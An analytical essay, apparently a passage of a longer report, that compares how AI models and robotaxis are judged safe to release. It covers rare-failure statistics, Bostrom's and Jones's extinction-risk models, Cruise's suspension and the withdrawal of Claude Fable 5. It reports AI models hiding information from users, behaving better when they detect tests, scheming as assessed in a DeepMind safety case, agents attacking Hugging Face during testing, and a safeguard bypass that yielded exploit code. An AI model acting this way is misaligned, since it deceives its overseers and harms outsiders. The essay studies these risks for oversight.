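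Deliberate misuse is even harder to rule out, because an attacker chooses the request most likely to work. A developer would learn almost nothing from three million harmless conversations about what happens when a chemist spends a month looking for a wording that the model won't refuse. People can deliberately interfere with a driving system too, but most of the people it encounters are just travelling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

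The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's task stays the same even when its system changes, so engineers can run a new version through situations that the old one handled. Developers of general-purpose models release new versions partly to add new capabilities. Even the small GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour enough to make its earlier record misleading. On a strict reading of the formula, the count would restart with each version, and no frontier model stays in use for anything like 3,000 years.

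Finally, someone has to notice the failures, and with cars, people notice most of the serious ones. According to IIHS, the federal regulator at first required companies to report any physical contact. It introduced thresholds in June 2025, so recent counts of minor bumps may not be comparable with older ones, but a death is hard to miss under either rule.

An AI developer's logs record the conversation but usually not what happened afterward. If a man stops taking his heart pills on a chatbot's advice, the log may end with him thanking it. The victim of an AI-written fraud may never have used the model, and the developer has no logs when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. If a developer sees only one failure in ten, it needs ten times as much use to draw the same conclusion as if it saw them all. A large service could reach that amount, but the developer would also need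 to know the proportion, and more use doesn't help if it sees none of the failures.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They put OpenAI's o3 in situations where it could act covertly, for example by hiding information from the person it was working for. It did so in 13 per cent of cases, which fell to 0.4 per cent after training meant to stop this.

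Much of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may be real, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this belief reduced covert behaviour. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4 per cent, but the test can't measure how much higher.

Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. If a model recognises the test every time, even a million trials would measure only how it behaves when tested. This is less of a problem for cars, because road tests take place on real roads among real drivers. The closest equivalent for a model is to watch it doing real work for a limited group of users, as OpenAI did when it let its own staff use its long-running model.

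### Getting more from a small sample

Engineers can try to study rare events sooner by making them happen more often in simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues do this with a method called importance sampling. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the simulator makes this happen 100 times as often. Each resulting crash then counts as a hundredth of a crash, which gives the right average from far less simulated driving. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened in ordinary conditions, so the simulator has to include ordinary traffic as well as rare events.

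The correction works only if engineers know how often drivers cut in, which they can measure from traffic. Nobody has comparable figures for how often people will ask a chatbot to help them poison a reservoir, or how skilfully they will ask.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to learn more from a small sample. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it refuses today might succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. The paper therefore estimates the probability that each request will produce the harmful answer. If a model refuses 1,000 requests, an ordinary test records 1,000 identical results. The estimates might show a developer that one of those requests has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding and another has a 1 in a billion chance.

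The forecast depends on the most dangerous requests in the sample. Jones and colleagues took the ten with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. A branch of statistics that deals with extremes suggests that, among the most dangerous requests, the relationship between the score and its rarity should be close to a straight line:

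ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, and a and b come from fitting the line to those ten requests. Extending the line forecasts ψ for a larger n. From 1,000 requests, for example, a developer can see how the danger grows between the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000, and use that to forecast the worst 1 in 100,000.

To test the method, the team had one model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then put these requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous one among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the worse mistake because it would falsely reassure the developer.

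A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 counts as accurate if the true rate is anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But the forecast is still much more informative than the sample-size rule, under which 1,000 refusals alone rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

The method is also useful when risk adds up over many requests that are each unlikely to produce dangerous output. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

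However, they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and deployed models handle billions of requests a day. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute, but many other outputs would serve a real attacker. In a smaller experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write full answers and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

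The more serious limit is that the larger and smaller sets of requests came from the same source. The method corrects for having too few trials, but not for attackers who adapt or for a model with new tools. It also requires a named behaviour to look for, so OpenAI could have used it to forecast how often GPT-4o would flatter users only if someone had already thought of measuring flattery.

### Safety cases

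A developer needs the 3,000 system-years only if it relies on the record alone. We can conclude that a pocket calculator won't launch a cyberattack without observing it for centuries, because there is a good argument that it can't. A safety case, which California already requires for automated vehicles, sets out such an argument in full, with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

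In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to do severe harm this way, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting undetected and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both steps are correct, Gemini could not do severe harm by scheming, and this can be shown without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

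Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case and published their findings as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for making the case public and unusually explicit. However, they could not tell from the model's documentation or DeepMind's safety framework whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. DeepMind had little contact with them, so the answer may exist inside the company, but outsiders can't treat the safety case as the reason for the release.

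The reviewers also questioned the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in Britain alone, without anyone hiding anything. Their other main example was an erroneous software deployment that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. That example is weaker because the loss was below their own threshold for severe harm, which was a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about a model acting deliberately. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that someone with the right access can do enormous damage through a single change that passes ordinary checks.

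The reviewers had to choose a threshold for "severe harm" because DeepMind had not defined the term in its safety case. DeepMind also said the case covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Gmail and Android. A robotaxi safety case would have the same defect if it didn't specify whether the car would drive in one suburb or across the country.

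The argument also depends on tests of the abilities that would help a model recognise a test. A model would need some of these abilities to do badly on purpose, so one that largely lacked them probably couldn't fake its results. But the tests become less trustworthy as models approach the threshold, which is when a developer most needs them.

That could happen quickly, because situational awareness also makes a model more useful and developers are working to improve it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that such a case state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. For a developer that releases several models a year, this probably means rechecking the argument before each release and holding a model back if the argument no longer applies.

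## How large the harm can be and who is exposed

A safety case can be wrong, so whoever approves a release also needs to know how much harm could result if it is. The harm from an automated fleet's ordinary mistakes has a fairly low upper limit, which is the main reason average crash rates are a reasonable basis for releasing one.

### When averages are enough

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and an automated fleet does 1 per cent of the driving. With human drivers, about 400 people a year would die over those miles. If the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, 360 people die, 40 fewer each year. If the regulator has misjudged the cars and they are 10 per cent more dangerous, 440 people die, 40 more each year.

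The average is also a good guide to any single year, because the deaths come from hundreds of separate crashes. A fleet that averages 360 deaths a year would have about 320 to 400 in 19 years out of 20. A toll of 440 would stand out within a year if the regulator knew the figure for human drivers well.

A trial can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody knows whether the cars are better. Suppose the fleet is equally likely to be good or bad, and the regulator would stop a bad fleet after one year. Over ten years a good fleet saves 400 lives, whereas a bad one causes 40 extra deaths before it is stopped. On average the trial saves 180 lives. The trial is worthwhile because the possible loss is small, is spread across many separate crashes, and can be detected before it grows.

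### When many cars fail together

Many faults shared across the fleet would not weaken this reasoning much, although correlated failure is the obvious threat to it. Suppose a software update doubled the fleet's death rate. About seven more people would die each week, so about 30 more would die if engineers took a month to find the fault. That would be a scandal and would cancel most of a year's benefit, but the regulator would still face the same kind of decision.

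A fault that affects every car at once is more dangerous than one that causes crashes gradually, because there are no early crashes to warn anyone. The worst case is probably a hacked fleet. One per cent of American driving is about 32 billion miles a year, which would take roughly half a million cars driving 60,000 miles each. If an attacker took over all of them and one in 100 killed somebody, about 5,000 people would die. A fleet that saves 40 lives a year would take 125 years to save that many.

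On these figures, a yearly chance of such an attack above 0.8 per cent would wipe out the benefit of cars that are 10 per cent safer. If the cars prevented 80 per cent of deaths instead, they would save 320 lives a year and the threshold would rise to 6.4 per cent. A slight safety advantage can therefore offset only a very small risk of disaster, which is another weakness in the case for putting cars on general sale once they are 10 per cent safer.

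Regulators can lower the limit, though, because it grows with the size of the fleet. The same attack on a fleet of 4,000 cars would kill about 40 people. Ten companies with separate software and security would also be harder to attack at once than one company with all the cars. Even the attack on half a million cars would kill about as many people as the country's roads kill in six or seven weeks.

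General-purpose AI runs in far more copies than an automated vehicle fleet does, and those copies share the same faults. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users within days. If it had led one user in a million to a ruinous decision, it would have harmed 500 people. That harm is bounded and comparable to a bad fault in a large fleet, but the AI harms that people worry about most are much bigger.

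### A small chance of a vast loss

Consider a hypothetical AI system that saves 10,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives a year, ten times the gain. Yet the system would have a 99 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe in its first decade, and by then it would have saved 100,000 people and its record would look better than Waymo's.

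The decision depends almost entirely on the size of the small probability. At 1 in 10,000, expected gains and losses are equal. At 1 in 100,000, the expected number of lives saved is ten times the number lost. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by watching the system, since ruling out even the largest would take thousands of system-years of observation. In the car example above, an error of ten percentage points in the safety estimate leads to 40 deaths a year, whereas a tenfold error in this probability, in either direction, can determine whether a release is good or terrible.

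A far-fetched story about catastrophe isn't enough reason to block a release. Somebody could invent a 1 in 100,000 risk for almost any technology, and often an equally small chance that the technology would prevent a catastrophe. But experts have specific reasons to worry about AI, and a good average outcome doesn't address them. Someone who favours release needs either an argument that the probability of catastrophe is extremely low or a benefit large enough to set against the catastrophe.

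### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, claims that there is such a benefit. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, though he declines to define it exactly. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient who will probably die within months without it. The operation might kill her, but success would give her many healthy years. The patient stands for humanity, and her disease stands for ordinary mortality, which amounts to about 170,000 deaths a day.

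His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

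(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The break-even risk of 97 per cent comes from the assumption that success makes life 35 times as long. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet slowed human ageing much, so the 1,400-year figure is a guess about what a technology that doesn't exist could do.

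### How long the patient should wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom models this by letting the risk of universal death fall as safety research advances. Call the risk at the start p₀ and the rate at which it falls r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40 in his model) and m₁ after a success (1/1,400). The launch date that gives existing people the most years of life is then

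t\* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best date is 9.4 years away.

Rearranging the formula gives the simpler rule of launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent, whatever the initial risk. In the example, the model therefore recommends waiting nine years and then launching with a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone. When research removes half the risk each year, the threshold is 3.4 per cent, because waiting a little longer then reduces the risk much more.

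The later models add assumptions, and each column in the table keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left. The figures come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong.

| Starting risk, and share removed each year | Basic model | Each future year counts 3 per cent less than the one before | Life after success is twice as good | Extra years of life matter less and less |
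|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, a tenth | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20 per cent, a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50 per cent, a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 per cent, a hundredth | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80 per cent, a hundredth | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

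Bostrom finds a stable pattern here, in which long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a middling pace. That fits the upper rows, but with a starting risk of 50 per cent and slow progress, the best choice shifts from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again, depending on how much people care about the distant future and how good they expect it to be. Safety research won't settle these matters of taste and guesswork.

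Bostrom also considers a developer that has built a superintelligent system but not yet deployed it. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first. This often makes a pause of some months or a few years worthwhile. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer uses tests during the pause to estimate roughly how dangerous the system is, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. This approach is close to what a careful supporter of iterative deployment would want, except that the learning happens before the launch.

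He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. He most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay fits that description, although no company's lead is long enough to allow a much longer one.

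### What a year's delay would have to buy

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.3 billion. If successful AI ended all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.

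Although 62 million deaths is an enormous loss, this standard can be easy to meet. If the risk is 50 per cent and a year's research removes a tenth of it, the delay lowers the risk by five percentage points, nearly seven times the reduction required. At that rate, delay stops being worthwhile only when the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent.

That is well below the 19 per cent risk at which launching becomes optimal in Bostrom's basic model. The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This gives the right average life expectancy, but it is more than three times today's death rate, because most people alive now will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With today's rate, the same rule would mean waiting until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent. That threshold would rise as the present population aged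 and its death rate increased.

The 0.75-point figure also depends on AI saving everybody. If it ended only a tenth of deaths, or ended all deaths for only a tenth of people, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by just 0.075 points. The calculation is also about delaying the medical benefits, not public access. If researchers could use the system to find cures while everyone else waited, postponing its general release would cause far fewer deaths than delaying the cures.

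### Whom the calculation counts

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He adopts this view for the purposes of the paper and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His earlier writing shows that this restriction matters more than any number in his models.

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) argued that if future people count too, safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that every second's delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. Even so, because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is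 ten million years.

If only existing people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. That threshold falls to a ten-millionth of a point, more than seven million times smaller, if everyone who might ever live counts. Bostrom's two answers are consistent, since he wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to put more weight on speed. But anyone who gives future generations even a small share of the weight will get an answer much closer to the lower threshold, which favors caution.

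The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angry about the choice. He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing while still being able to say it isn't his own view, and he argues that a scholar is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Replying to similar criticism under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that philosophers often work out what a single view implies.

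That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of some sentences in it. Oliver Habryka pointed out in the same discussion that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if nobody cares about future people. The version on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, which the LessWrong version rightly softens to "plausible".

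Habryka's deeper objection was that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. If they had, we probably wouldn't be here. He added that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people were sure of happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever exist, and pointed to the debts they leave behind. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Both can be right, because people seem to care about future generations much less than about themselves and their families, but a good deal more than zero. A calculation that gives future generations no weight therefore doesn't describe what people care about.

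It also leaves out other things that living people want. Jan Kulveit, another critic on LessWrong, mentioned wanting the world not to end and to live in a world one understands. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently after a cancer diagnosis, but his guess is probably closer to public opinion than the 97 per cent figure is. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that such preferences do matter, and said that caring about one's children favours waiting while caring about one's parents favours speed.

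Some critics accept the person-affecting view but dispute the list of outcomes. One commenter argued that AI could produce something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. Others said that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay. In his paper's example, if we became confident that the risks of ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now. Work on ageing would therefore allow more time for work on AI safety, which should appeal to both sides.

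### How much extra income is worth

AI today mostly offers cheaper services and higher output, not extra centuries of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction those gains could justify. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. He admits he made up the risk figure, but the model is useful for what it shows about people's attitudes to money.

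A year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars by the usual estimates, or about six times the 40,000 dollars a person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption but carries a 1 per cent risk of death, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should eventually stop using AI.

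How soon people should stop using AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being (economists call this log utility), that value falls slowly. People should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, as many economists assume, there is a ceiling on how much money can add to a life. With a standard version of that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all under either assumption.

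In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI, and calculates the largest risk worth taking. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

| Largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking | γ about 1 (slow) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
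| Infinite consumption at once | 93 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Growth of 10 per cent a year, and lives twice as long | 57 per cent | 29 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 justifies far more risk. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk are both measured in years of living, and that longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer.

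This helps explain why the net-benefit argument works so well for automated cars, which put lives at risk in order to save lives. The benefit of a chatbot that mainly speeds up office work is higher consumption, and on Jones's figures people who are already well off should accept very little extinction risk for that. To justify a large risk, a developer has to appeal to medical benefits, as Bostrom and Amodei both do, and show that the model in question will save lives.

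Even the lower cut-offs are probably too generous. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Bostrom's models have the same feature. But if a plague killed 800 million people, more than seven billion others would survive to raise children and remember the dead, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two risks differ, and that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs.

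People also differ in how much they have to gain. According to Jones, someone in a very poor country might sensibly accept a greater risk for higher living standards than a comfortable American would. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business about his work raises the question of whose interests will guide AI. It would be worrying if the founders of AI companies had that influence, because they stand to gain more than almost anyone and have chosen a career that rewards big gambles.

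### Harm before release

AI systems can also put outsiders at risk before release, during testing. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and models under test reached outside organisations in at least one other case that year. A rule about release would not have protected anyone in these cases.

Cars can also do harm before release, as when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. But a test car can hurt only people on the streets where the company sends it, and a regulator can choose those streets. An AI agent that can get onto the internet can reach an organisation its developer never thought of.

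This weakens the second half of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a pause between building a system and launching it is safe only if the system stays contained until launch. Bostrom considers that the world might grow more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that this would make the best pause shorter. A shorter pause makes sense if the danger comes from elsewhere and a full launch would help remove it, but much less if the danger is that the unreleased system itself gets out, since launching it would hardly fix that. The developer would do better to secure its tests before building anything stronger.

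Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm concerns the same stage. If he is right, the important decision is whether to build such a system and connect it to anything, because the decision to release it comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Who agreed to the risk

A passenger who gets into a Waymo knows that there is no driver and can take a bus instead, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't chosen to share the road with it. She wasn't asked about sharing it with human drivers either, including drunk ones. If the robotaxi is less likely to hit her than the driver it replaced, she has good reason to accept it even without being asked. She also has some protection, because she can usually see which car hit her, she can sue its owner, and she can vote for a state government that orders the cars off the road.

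Road workers are a harder case, because a car that is safer on average may be more likely to enter the closed lane where they work. But they are few and easy to find. A regulator can consult them or keep the cars away from them, as California did when it barred Waymo from the freeways.

Like passengers, users of AI choose to use it, but they may not know that a recent update has made their chatbot flatter them. The people around them often have no choice. Victims of AI-written fraud did not agree to the risk, and neither did Hugging Face when it became a target. Unlike the cyclist, those exposed this way can't assume that the AI has replaced something more dangerous. It may have added a new danger, and they may get none of the benefit.

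A risk of extinction exposes everyone on Earth, including people who have never used a computer and people in countries that refuse the technology. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient decides about her own body and gets the extra years herself if the operation succeeds. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's wishes and hands the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the odds without giving up the decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He also expects the actual decision process to fall short of the ideal. His reply describes the paper's purpose fairly, but it leaves open whose permission is needed.

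Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse. He proposes that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could seek that consent, and a majority could still impose a deadly risk on a minority. But voters already let elected governments impose small risks on them, including the risk from robotaxis, and it would be odd to require less agreement for a much larger risk.

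A developer also can't assume that people would agree if asked. Nearly all road users share an interest in safer cars, so one can reasonably guess their answer, but Bostrom's own analysis implies that people's interests in superintelligence conflict. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. Critics who expect to live another 50 years should take this argument seriously, but it relies on the worst off getting the treatments. In his models everyone gets the longer life, and he leaves aside how the benefits would be shared between countries. If the cures went to the rich first, a poor farmer would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and might die of old age before he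 benefited.

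## Whether a release can be taken back

People who never agreed to a risk have less to fear from it if somebody can end it. How completely it can be ended depends on what has to be undone. A developer might shut a system down in an hour, but there might still be copies of it, people it has harmed and people who can no longer work without it.

Access is usually the easiest part of a release to undo. Waymo can call its taxis back to the depot, and Anthropic can stop its computers from answering requests. Copies are harder to withdraw, because a company can recall only the ones it controls. Even if a model never leaves its developer's computers, a rival can give another model some of its abilities by training that model on its answers, a method called distillation.

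Withdrawing a model mostly doesn't undo the harm it has already done. If an attacker uses a model to find a hole in a bank's software, he will still know about the hole after the model is switched off. Habits and institutions take longer to form, but they can be the hardest to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs drove the early choice of technology and the industry kept using it, although other choices might have been safer.

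### How California stopped Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that this second movement may have made the injuries worse.

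Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day, but the video ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation of safety information among the reasons. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could apply to get its permits back once it had met the DMV's conditions.

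Access to the cars ended on the day of the order, and nobody else had copies to keep running. San Franciscans could still take a bus or an ordinary taxi. But the DMV issued the order 22 days after the crash, and for the first 11 days it did not have the full footage. A regulator can stop a dangerous fleet quickly only if it learns of the danger quickly, and the DMV relied on the company for the evidence.

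The suspension was also harder to reverse than it looked. Cruise grounded its cars nationwide, its founder resigned, and the company later dismissed nine executives and a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Its return to the road got no further than running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston. The ride service had been paused for more than a year when General Motors, Cruise's owner, unexpectedly stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 (Mathews, 2024).

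General Motors said it ended Cruise's robotaxi service because of the time and money needed to expand it, and because of growing competition. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than 10 billion dollars, against revenue of less than 500 million. A richer or more patient owner might have waited for the permits. Still, a regulator that intends only to pause a service can't be sure a company will be left to resume it. The public lost little because Waymo was expanding at the time, but it would have lost more if Cruise had been the only company with working cars.

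### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. By midnight on Friday, both were offline for everyone.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring permission before any foreign national, in America or abroad, could use either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its users, as it explained in *Redeploying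 Fable 5* (2026).

The reasons are less certain, because the government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same task to older models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

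In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official put more of the blame on the company's unwillingness to address the problem and the distrust this caused. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report had a single source, and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

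Both sides agree that the bypass was the trigger, but almost all the public evidence about how serious it was comes from Anthropic. If the company is right, the withdrawal removed hardly any dangerous capability. Officials could not have been sure of that on 12 June, because a method that opens one small gap in a model's safeguards might open others. A short halt to check was defensible, but a ban on foreigners was a strange way to get one, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

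Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry if applied as a general standard. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the bypass. The classifier succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

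Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models.

The withdrawal was quick and the restoration complete, much as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. It helped that Fable 5 was three days old, so few people could have come to depend on it, and that Anthropic's older models kept running. But Mythos 5's partners lost a tool for defending their systems, and a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to change course.

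The case also gives some evidence that use reveals flaws that testing misses. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the government knew of a new bypass within three days. But Amazon was one of Anthropic's security partners, so a release limited to those partners might also have revealed the bypass.

### When anyone can hold a copy

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have come too late. The company could have closed its download page and asked other websites to delete their copies, but it could not have deleted the copies already on people's computers. It could have offered the people who had those copies the new classifier, but those most likely to misuse the model would have had no reason to install it. Much of the difference between the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 comes from separate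 safeguards around the same underlying model, including classifiers that someone running the weights at home could leave out.

Hoefer says that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the disputed demonstration, belongs to a family that the Chinese developer Moonshot publishes with open weights. Even if the demonstration had been dangerous, switching off Fable 5 would not have stopped anyone who already had Kimi from reproducing it.

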